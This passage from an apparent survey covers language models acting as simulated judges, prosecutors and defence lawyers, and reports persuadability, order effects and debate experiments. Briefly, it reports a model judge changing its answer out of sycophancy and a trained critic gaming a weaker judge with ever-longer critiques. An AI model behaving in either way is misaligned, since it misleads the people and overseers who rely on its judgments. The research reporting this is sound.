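| Offence | Does the conduct meet the definition of the crime? | doubts about the act, its consequences or the defendant's intent |
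| Unlawfulness | Was the conduct justified? | self-defence, necessity |
| Culpability | Can the defendant be held responsible? | insanity, young age, duress |

At each stage, the judge gives a first view, the lawyer challenges it, and the judge decides again. The final prompt limits the judge to defence points that fit the stated facts. If the defence wins at any of the three stages, the case ends in an acquittal.

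One worked example is a real case from 2019. After a quarrel over a card game, a 76-year-old man came to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him and wounded him. Someone took the knife away. The defendant pinned the man down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes while calling the police twice, and the man died.

At the unlawfulness stage, the model first considered the force excessive because the danger had ended with the loss of the knife. The defence call added no facts but read those in the file differently, arguing that the man was still struggling and making threats, and that the restraint lasted only until the police came. The judge then found the conduct justified.

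### Results on real acquittals

Earlier tests mostly created innocent defendants by rewriting the facts of guilty cases. Jeong and Lee instead collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts. The courts convicted in 1,291 cases, found no proven offence in 1,464, found the conduct justified in 431, and found the defendant not responsible in 226. Jeong and Lee located the acquittals by keyword, and a police investigator checked which stage each belonged to.

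With Qwen2.5 7B, OBJECTION had a false guilty rate of 16.7% on these cases. The rate was 82.9% for a rival method, LJPIV, for which Jeong and Lee fine-tuned (trained further) the same model on rewritten Chinese cases. This comparison makes OBJECTION look better than it should, because LJPIV also acquitted half of the guilty defendants and so did worse than random guessing. LJPIV had apparently learned to recognise the artificial signs of innocence in its training data.

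Debate-Feedback is a stronger competing method, which the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes as debate between several models with an added check of their reliability. The debaters get identical prompts, so none is assigned to defend the accused. The table also includes a simple version that uses the four elements and three stages without a lawyer. Each cell gives the false guilty rate, then the false not-guilty rate where the paper reports one.

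| Model (year) | Simple version | Debate-Feedback | OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 84.5% / 10.0% | 43.0% / 5.3% | 16.7% / 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 90.2% / 1.2% | 37.0% / 50.7% | 29.9% / 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 36.7% / 45.1% | 7.7% / 70.7% | 46.4% / 19.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | 59.7% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 76.8% | 68.4% | 62.0% |

OBJECTION greatly reduced false convictions with Qwen and Gemma but increased them with Llama, which already acquitted nearly half of the guilty defendants in the simple version. It made almost no difference with GPT-4.1 mini. A defence role therefore doesn't reliably protect innocent defendants across model families. These results don't cover any model released in 2026.

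With Qwen, Debate-Feedback and OBJECTION each made about 48 errors in total per 100 innocent and 100 guilty defendants. Debate-Feedback convicted 43 of the innocent and acquitted 5 of the guilty, while OBJECTION convicted 17 of the innocent and acquitted 31 of the guilty.

Qwen wrongly acquitted 404 guilty defendants, 370 of them at the offence stage. In about 68% of those 370 cases, its reasoning found that the conduct met the definition of the crime, but its output label was "NO". Similar labelling errors may have acquitted some innocent defendants by accident, which would make the false guilty rate lower than if the labels had matched the reasoning. These errors were much rarer in the two commercial models, which also gained less from OBJECTION on real acquittals.

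### The price of fewer false convictions

The paper's clearest trade-off, shown in its first results table, is for Qwen2.5 7B on CAIL, a set of Chinese cases with artificial innocent defendants. Replacing the simple version with OBJECTION cut false convictions from 53 to 11 per 100 innocent defendants, but raised false acquittals from 4 to 34 per 100 guilty ones.

With equal numbers of innocent and guilty defendants, that reduces total errors from 57 to 45 per 200 cases. But if a court tried 1,000 people and only 50 were innocent, false convictions would fall from about 27 to 5, while false acquittals would rise from about 37 to 322. The court would free roughly 13 more guilty people for each additional innocent person it spared.

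Jeong and Lee open with the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If letting ten guilty people escape is the most we would accept to spare one innocent person, the change is worthwhile only when more than about 6.6% of defendants are innocent, the point where 0.30 × the guilty share equals ten times 0.425 × the innocent share. This assumes that the test's error rates would hold in a real court.

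Jeong and Lee conclude that the lawyer moves the decision boundary without improving the reasoning. If the judge scored each case for guilt and convicted above a threshold, a lawyer who raised the threshold would produce more acquittals of both innocent and guilty people. Better reasoning would separate the two groups more clearly, so wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals could both fall.

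They tested this by removing only the lawyer from the full system and, separately, by replacing the lawyer with a neutral critic. The next table gives the results for CAIL and ELAM, another dataset with artificial innocent defendants.

| Version (Qwen2.5 7B) | CAIL: false guilty / false not guilty | ELAM: false guilty / false not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Full OBJECTION | 10.7% / 33.9% | 23.2% / 21.6% |
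| Lawyer removed | 27.9% / 37.1% | 38.8% / 2.0% |
| Neutral critic instead of lawyer | 55.7% / 5.7% | 56.4% / 2.0% |
| Simple version | 53.2% / 3.9% | 56.4% / 5.6% |

On ELAM, adding the defence lawyer led the judge to convict about 16 fewer of every 100 innocent defendants, but also to acquit about 20 more of every 100 guilty ones. This is consistent with a shift in the judge's threshold for conviction. On CAIL, adding the lawyer lowered both error rates, so it seems to have improved the decisions there, beyond any shift in threshold.

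In the CAIL figures, the system without a lawyer already acquitted 37% of guilty defendants, so the lawyer did not cause the rise in such acquittals from 4% in the simple version to 34% in the full system. The lawyer accounts for about 17 of the 42 percentage points by which false convictions fell, and other differences between the two versions account for the rest.

### The defence role or a second look

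The neutral critic's results were close to those of the simple version on both sets, and it led to more false convictions than having no critic. Something in the lawyer prompt therefore matters beyond the second look at the case that an extra model call provides.

Besides assigning a role, the lawyer prompt instructs the model to raise doubts about guilt, quote from the facts and consider specific defences at each stage. Comparing the lawyer with a neutral critic given the same list of defences would show how much the role itself adds.

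The list is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. In the Korean cases, most acquittals at the offence stage rested on weak evidence rather than a named defence, yet Qwen's false guilty rate for those cases fell from 85.8% with the simple version to 17.1% with OBJECTION.

The tone of the instructions also has a large effect. With a softer version of the lawyer prompt, Qwen's false guilty rate on the Korean cases was 58.8%, compared with 16.7% for the standard version. Both prompts assign a defence lawyer, so anyone who reports the effect of a "defence role" should publish the full wording.

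The result also depends on the model's earlier training. The LJPIV model had already been fine-tuned to look for innocence. When Jeong and Lee added their lawyer, the model acquitted almost everyone, including more than 98% of guilty defendants on both artificial sets.

### Simulating the whole trial

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, which simulates a Chinese criminal trial from opening formalities through questioning, evidence and debate to the defendant's final statement. DeepSeek-V3 plays the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer. Before the trial, every agent except the stenographer plans a strategy using statutes and similar cases, then revises it after each stage.

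SimCourt predicts sentences but not guilt. The test used 200 real cases and checked whether the predicted prison term fell in the right statutory range, and whether the court granted probation or imposed a fine.

| Version | Prison term in right range | Probation | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 85.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% |
| Full SimCourt | 88.0% | 73.0% | 83.5% |
| No trial | 87.0% | 50.5% | 68.0% |
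| No strategies | 88.0% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| No memory of earlier stages | 85.0% | 69.5% | 83.0% |

The trial hardly affected accuracy on the prison range but raised accuracy on probation by 22.5 points. For fines, removing the strategies lowered accuracy as much as removing the whole trial, so the courtroom exchange helped only when the participants had prepared strategies.

Debate alone was not enough to produce these gains. AgentCourt, a simpler simulation that used the same model and search tools, was only 50% accurate on probation. PLJP, a method that searches for precedents and has no advocates, was 69% accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not remove the prosecutor and the defence attorney separately, so their results do not show which role helped.

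Three legal experts also compared SimCourt's transcripts with those of 20 real trials. They preferred the simulated prosecutor and defence attorney overall in every case, and the simulated judge in 95%. But real transcripts record spontaneous speech, which reads less smoothly than text from a model. The experts preferred the simulation in only 40% of cases when judging whether the prosecutor questioned the defendant lawfully. In one example, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions.

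### Training advocates against each other

*ASP2LJ* (2025) trains its lawyer models through adversarial self-play, in which copies of Qwen1.5 7B argue opposite sides of invented cases. GPT-4o writes the cases from randomly chosen Chinese statutes. The lawyers produce several versions of each argument, and GPT-4o scores them for use of law, logic and depth. Training then makes the model more likely to write arguments like the best version and less likely to write arguments like the worst. A judge also based on Qwen1.5 7B reads the trained lawyers' arguments.

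The next table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the criminal cases in a set of 120 rare cases.

| Version | Charge | Prison term | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.850 | 0.161 | 0.107 |
| Untrained lawyers | 0.823 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| No arguments | 0.798 | 0.135 | 0.093 |
| No search for laws and cases | 0.779 | 0.130 | 0.055 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.835 | 0.439 | 0.156 |

The lawyers' arguments raised the charge score by about five points, and roughly half of that gain came from training the lawyers. That half amounts to at most three cases, so it could be due to chance. Removing the search tool reduced performance more than removing the arguments did. GPT-4 alone predicted prison terms far better than the simulated trial with a weaker model.

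On another set of 120 cases, a second round of training raised the charge score from 0.90 to 0.95, but the prison-term score fell from 0.10 to 0.06, its level before training.

### Newer models and the judge's persona

Results with models from late 2025 and 2026 come mainly from civil cases. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared judgments written directly from the facts with those written after a simulated trial. Qwen3.5 27B played both parties, and Kimi-K2.5 graded how closely each judgment matched the real one.

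Across 100 Chinese cases, the simulated trial raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi-K2.5 as judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek, and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. The gains are small, and the grader was one of the models under test. Kimi improved most clearly at deciding who was liable and for how much of the loss.

Chen and colleagues then changed the judge's persona in 30 of the cases, with Kimi-K2.5 as the judge. This is one of the few tests of different judge prompts on the same legal cases.

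| Change to the simulation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.47 |
| No search for statutes | 5.09 |
| No facts established by the court | 4.95 |
| Judge with high empathy | 4.91 |
| Formalist judge | 4.84 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 |
| Judge who puts substance before form | 4.57 |

Every persona lowered the score, each by slightly more than withholding the court's findings of fact did. Thirty cases are too few to rank the personas, but the consistent drop is a reason not to give a model judge a temperament or a legal philosophy. The comparison doesn't test the effect of leaving out the judge role, because the unchanged version also assigned it.

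Changing the advocates' prompts also affected the score, which rose to 5.82 with a stronger plaintiff and fell to 4.91 with a stronger defendant. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff makes the claims and remedies easier to identify. Stronger advocates may also win more often, in which case a stronger plaintiff would improve the match if plaintiffs had won most of the real cases.

Models also differ in how well they play a lawyer. In LegalWorld, Zuo and colleagues changed the model behind one lawyer and kept Qwen3.5-Plus in the other roles. GPT-5.2 was best at using evidence in a first trial, with a score of 0.61 out of 1, but was worse than Kimi-K2.5 at identifying the parties in first-instance documents (0.53 against 0.80). The simulated judgments matched real ones fairly well, scoring 8.28 out of 10. The study had no single-model baseline, so it can't show whether the separate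 roles contributed to that result.

### Cost and confidence

*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) tested whether a courtroom debate helps predict which young Americans will be rearrested within three years. A prosecutor argues that the person will be rearrested, a defence lawyer argues the opposite, and each speaks three times. The judge updates its prediction and confidence figure after each exchange.

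Across 16 small open models, the best accuracy with the debate was 76%, compared with 77% for the best model answering directly. Always predicting "no" would have been right about 72% of the time. The debate used about 9,100 tokens per case, 11 to 14 times as many as one step-by-step answer. It made the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, more consistent across models.

The judge model's stated confidence did not track its accuracy, even though it had read arguments for both outcomes. Chun and colleagues therefore describe the transcripts as plausible explanations, not as evidence that a prediction is right.

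## How far arguments and their order move a model judge

Persuadability is how much a model judge's decision depends on who argues each side and how well. A defence argument can lower false convictions in a simulated trial, but a judge that is too persuadable will decide cases by the advocates' skill.

A judge needs to be somewhat persuadable, because the right to be heard means little if the judge has already decided, and a judge who has heard both sides is more likely to reach the right answer. But a judge who is too easily persuaded favours whoever can afford the better lawyer.

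### Appeals argued by stronger and weaker models

Suttle and Lillis measured how persuadable language models are on 15 real appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. They drew the US cases from the 500 questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compiled for *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. In that study, leading models sometimes named different winners when asked the same question more than once.

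GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Suttle and Lillis chose them to differ in persuasiveness, and GPT-5.1 proved the strongest and GPT-4o the weakest. Each model wrote 300 arguments of up to 300 words, half from the facts alone and half from the facts plus a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

In each trial, a judge model received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. It then named the party that should win. Each of the 20 judge set-ups decided 1,200 trials. Most set-ups came in pairs that used the same model with more and less reasoning.

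The advocates argued for randomly chosen sides, so before a judge that ignored the arguments, each would win about half the time. The two measures of persuadability record how far the results depart from half:

- **Pairwise persuadability:** p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials between them.
- **Population persuadability:** add up |m₁ − m₂| for all pairs of advocates, then divide by twice the total number of trials.

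If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against another, p₂ is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. Both measures run from 0 to 0.5, and adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate. Chance alone keeps p₂ above zero, because p₂ counts departures from an even split in either direction. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would produce a p₂ of about 0.04, or a win rate of 54%.

### Results by judge model

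The next table converts the scores to win rates for trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts. The first figure in each cell is for the set-up with more reasoning, and the second is for the one with less.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's wins, average of all pairs | Stronger advocate's wins, most uneven pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% / 63% | 73% / 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% / 61% | 67% / 66% |
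| GPT-5.1 | 61% / 62% | 72% / 73% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 69% / 69% | 87% / 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% / 65% | 82% / 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% / 63% | 82% / 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% / 65% | 85% / 80% |
| GPT-5 nano | 64% / 59% | 72% / 63% |
| Magistral Small / Mistral Small | 61% / 62% | 72% / 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62% / 62% | 71% / 71% |

Every set-up was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. Suttle and Lillis found that, across both kinds of argument, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, and about 90% of the time in the most uneven contests. The large commercial models were less persuadable than the large open ones from DeepSeek and Qwen. All the judges in the table are models from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

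None of these judges had a persona. They were prompted for "legal analysis of how you think" a US, English or Irish court "should decide", and the advocates were prompted for the strongest argument without being called lawyers. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, a news report on the study, describes a contest between an AI prosecutor and an AI defence, but the prompts only named the parties. The results therefore serve as a no-role baseline and cannot show whether telling a model "You are a judge" would make it harder to persuade.

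### Why some small models seem hard to persuade

GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score. A low score can mean that a judge is independent, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and is in effect guessing.

Suttle and Lillis separated the two explanations with a one-sided test. They asked each model to decide the case without arguments, then again with one argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite result. In another test, they reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in both tests.

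| Judge model (more / less reasoning) | New answer after one opposing argument | Different winner in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% / 18% | 18% / 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% / 11% | 11% / 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% / 19% | 17% / 14% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% / 76% | 24% / 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% / 81% | 26% / 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% / 29% | 22% / 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 82% / 77% | 27% / 26% |
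| GPT-5 nano | 70% / 82% | 31% / 58% |
| Magistral Small / Mistral Small | 86% / 75% | 38% / 35% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72% / 81% | 31% / 28% |

With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 nano changed its answer 82% of the time after reading one side's argument. It also named a different winner in 58% of the reversed trials, roughly the rate expected by chance. Its low persuadability score therefore seems to reflect a failure to compare arguments. The large commercial models seldom changed their answers after a single argument, so their low scores more plausibly reflect an assessment of the case.

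That steadiness partly depended on the form of the conversation. When the prompt also contained the model's own first answer, with the opposing argument as the user's reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 55% to 66% of trials instead of 11% to 18%. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often than before, in 6% to 11% of trials. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, which has less effect when two opposing parties argue and there is no single user to agree with. If Claude changes its answer after a lawyer argues back in a chat, that is therefore not strong evidence for the lawyer's position.

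### Legal content and style

A model judge swayed by good legal points is less worrying than one swayed by good prose. To test whether content matters, Suttle and Lillis had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen the real lawyers' arguments. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates between 51% and 68%, though only one result was significant on its own. Persuadability was also lower for Irish cases than for US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know less Irish law, so this suggests they were responding partly to legal substance.

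Other results suggest that legal quality was not the only influence. For each of 180 pairs of arguments, two law graduates chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the models did, but neither put GPT-4o last. Their ratings are a weak standard because the two graduates agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, about 10 more than expected by chance.

Model families also responded differently to the number of points an advocate made. The advocate with more points won 55% to 59% of the time when a Qwen3 model was the judge, but only 43% to 45% of the time when Gemini 3 Pro was. Some of this may reflect which model wrote the longer list.

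The study does not score the decisions for correctness, but its figures can be compared with the real outcomes. At its higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly preferred one party in 13 of the 15 cases, and that party had won in six of them. The preferred party had won in six of 12 such cases for Gemini 3 Pro and five of 11 for GPT-5.1, also at their higher reasoning settings. These results are about what guessing would produce, but a majority ruling is a poor measure of correctness for cases chosen because judges disagreed.

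Good advocacy presumably sways human judges too, but none decided the same cases, so it is unknown whether a 60% win rate for the stronger advocate is unusually high. Suttle and Lillis consider the acceptable level of persuadability a political question. According to *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be “Talked Into” Verdicts*, a summary by the Irish public-interest law organisation PILA, they want courts to know how easily a system is persuaded before deploying it.

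### The order of the arguments

The order of the parties can decide a case, although some of the answers that changed in the reversed trials would have changed anyway. Without arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its higher reasoning setting gave its usual answer to a case 97% of the time, so two identical runs should differ in at most about 6% of trials (2 × 0.97 × 0.03). Reversing the order changed the answer in 18% of trials, well above that.

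For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evidence that argument order matters is weaker than Suttle and Lillis suggest. Reversing the order changed 11% of its answers, but identical runs could differ in up to 15% of trials, because the model gave its usual answer 92% of the time. This comparison is rough, since adding arguments may change how much a model's answers vary.

Some judges consistently favoured one position. Mistral Small chose the party presented second in 65% of trials, and both Claude Haiku set-ups did so in 59%. Qwen3 8B with reasoning chose the first party in 58%. Always presenting the claimant first would therefore help claimants if Qwen3 8B with reasoning were the judge, but hurt them if Mistral Small or Claude Haiku were.

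Order also affects models that grade summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when a grader had to choose between two summaries, swapping their order changed its choice in 24% of comparisons for GPT-OSS 120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

### The order of the evidence in criminal cases

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether the order of evidence changes how guilty a defendant appears. Each of their six simplified Polish criminal cases had one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the trials, on average, the model also gave a rating after the first block.

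Each model made 720 final ratings per prompt, all in separate sessions. For comparison, Bessis and colleagues used 715 ratings from an earlier experiment with Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people. The table shows the average final rating when the exonerating evidence came last, then when the incriminating evidence came last.

| Who rated the cases | One rating at the end | A rating after each block |
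|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 → 4.77 (+1.23) | 4.24 → 6.04 (+1.80) |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 → 5.02 (+0.23) | 4.75 → 5.35 (+0.60) |
| People | 4.54 → 5.38 (+0.84) | 4.00 → 5.77 (+1.77) |

The same evidence therefore made the defendant look guiltier when the incriminating part came last. Averaged over both procedures, the difference was about 0.67 standard deviations for GPT-4o, 0.45 for people and 0.18 for GPT-5.2. Even the GPT-5.2 difference was highly significant.

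Giving an early rating also changed the model's final one. In GPT-4o, it raised the final guilt rating whichever evidence came last, but in GPT-5.2 it did so only when the incriminating evidence came last. An office that asks a model for a preliminary assessment before the file is complete could therefore affect the final assessment.

Bessis and colleagues then tried three other system prompts. In the one that assigned a role, they told the model to act as a legal expert and stressed impartiality, fairness and accuracy. The baseline prompt was the standard "You are a helpful assistant". The table shows how much each prompt changed the order effect, in points on the ten-point scale.

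| System prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal expert | −0.19 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Reason carefully | −0.32 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Be ready to justify the rating | −0.16 (not significant) | +0.39 |

No prompt removed the order effect, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating nearly doubled it. The legal-expert role did not reliably help, and in GPT-5.2 it increased the influence of the early rating by 0.16 points. The experiment did not test judge, prosecutor or defence personas. The models had to reply with only a number, and letting them write out their reasoning might have changed the result.

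*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* found that simulated jurors in criminal cases tended to keep their early impressions, so an office can't correct for order by assuming that the last item always counts most. It can instead run each case in both orders and send the cases with different results to a person.

### When better debaters led to more correct answers

An older experiment seems to contradict the worry about persuasive advocates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a judge answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the two debaters each defended a different one for three rounds. A program marked which quotations appeared in the story, and the judge was told to trust only those.

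The comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive, but fell when lone consultants became more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, while a consultant arguing for a wrong answer had no opponent to expose the error.

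These results are compatible with those of Suttle and Lillis, since better advocacy on both sides can help a judge even if a gap between the sides distorts the result. Khan and colleagues measured accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model, so both sides improved together. Suttle and Lillis paired unequal advocates, as often happens in real courts.

The benefit of debate may carry over better to disputes about what a document says than to disputes about how to interpret it. In the debates Khan and colleagues studied, a quotation from the story could settle who was right, and they warn that without verified quotations a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. In a split appeal, both sides can quote the same statute accurately and still disagree about what it means.

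### Later debate experiments

Debate has helped less when the judge can already see the relevant material, as a model judge with a case file can. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate also beat consultancy in mathematics, coding and logic, but did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone with the same information.

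In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. On code and logic problems, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals added no measurable improvement. Similarly, a single round kept most of the gain in several of Park and colleagues' puzzles.

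Model judges can also favor longer arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to convince a weaker judge about mathematics. Its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the judge reliable. Limiting the length of submissions would be an easy precaution for a simulated court too.

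Such tactics also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. Devices such as jargon, extra length and logical fallacies moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had already swayed at least one model.

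Assigning sides may also make one advocate more persuasive than the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. In a simulated trial, a model might therefore prosecute less persuasively in cases where it would otherwise favour acquittal.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the most recent comparison of people and models, found that debate clearly helped only people. It used debates about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (not quite a significant change) and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models had less room to improve than people because they started at 85%.

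Carro and colleagues also put a false general belief about the topic in some judges' system prompts. These judges rarely answered correctly, even after hearing both sides. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it, and GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but only from 4% to 20%. A false belief is a stronger instruction than "You are a prosecutor", but the result is still a reason not to rely on the parties' arguments to correct a slant in a hidden system prompt.

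## Models tested against human judges and judicial examinations

Several studies have a model decide a case as a judge would and compare its decision with those of people who decided the same case. Almost all of them keep the role fixed, so the results show how reliable a model judge is but not how the role affects its decisions. They are still relevant to role prompts because they show what a judge prompt produces and how much a model's decisions vary when the prompt stays the same.

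### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges had an hour to decide an appeal based on a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supported. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards those crimes.

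The experiment had a 2 × 2 design that varied the precedent and the defendant independently. Judges received an earlier appeal ruling that either did not require specific direction, which favoured upholding the conviction, or did require it, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either a man who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Sympathy for the defendant had no bearing on the legal question. In a later experiment, 91 law students decided the same appeal.

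GPT-4o decided the appeal 100 times, 25 times for each combination. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of that judgment and the precedent. The next table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates are calculated from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
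|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, mainly when the precedent favoured upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld slightly more convictions of the sympathetic defendant, but the difference was not significant. The precedent clearly affected GPT-4o and the students, but not the judges.

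Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. The table supports a weaker claim. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld 76% of the convictions. Overall, 61 of its 100 decisions matched the precedent, while a model that always upheld would have matched 50. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so departing from it was not necessarily an error. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may lean towards upholding because most real appeals fail.

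The human results are also uncertain because the 31 judges were split across four combinations, so each percentage is based on about eight people. The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured upholding, which is hard to explain except as chance.

No judge, student or GPT-4o run mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, although the judges' decisions varied with it. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for judges and 63% for students, and never discussed policy. A model judge's explanation can therefore look more legally correct than a human one without showing what led to the decision.

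### What changing the prompt did

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict how 25 judges would vote | 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every combination |
| Consider sympathy, because real judges often do | no sympathy effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared |
| Predict the votes of five fictional judges with different legal philosophies | two uphold, two reverse, one abstains |
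| Decide using one of those philosophies | upheld every time, under all five |
| As a legal scholar, say whether the trial court was right | stronger effect of precedent, and a sympathy effect |
| Decide as a participant in a social science experiment | about the same as the original prompt |

GPT-4o predicted that judges with different philosophies would disagree. But when a role prompt assigned it legal realism, which holds that judges also respond to morality and policy, it used moral and policy language to justify the same decision. Posner and Saran tested the philosophies only for the sympathetic defendant with a precedent for upholding, where GPT-4o had already upheld every time. An influence too weak to change that decision might still appear in a closer case.

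The legal-scholar prompt comes closest in these studies to testing the judge role, though it also changed the question from "affirm or reverse" to "correct or incorrect". According to Posner and Saran, it made GPT-4o more like a human judge because sympathy now had a significant effect (p = 0.012). But by their description, GPT-4o endorsed the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often, while the human judges had been more lenient to him. Posner and Saran also tested about half a dozen prompts for a sympathy effect. Even if sympathy had no effect under any of them, at least one result this strong would occur about 7% of the time.

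Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout showed the same kind of sympathy effect as the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reverse at one of two temperature settings, and Gemini 3 Pro showed none. Posner and Saran classify most of the models as closer to students than to judges, but Gemini 3 Pro was not very close to either. Its rate of upholding differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points and from the judges' by about 60. Gaps that large, without a sympathy effect, imply that it followed the precedent in nearly every run, including when the precedent favoured reversal. Not all models therefore share GPT-4o's lean towards upholding.

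### A rule and a standard

A war-crimes appeal is unusual, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) turned to a road accident case from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann, in which 61 US federal judges had to decide which state's law applied. A woman had been badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap.

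Some of them sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a looser standard of applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied which state the accident happened in and which the parties lived in, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

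GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 of its decisions under the prompt "You are a federal district judge." The table compares this result with those of the judges and other models.

| Decision-maker | Chose the expected law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| US federal judges | 52% |
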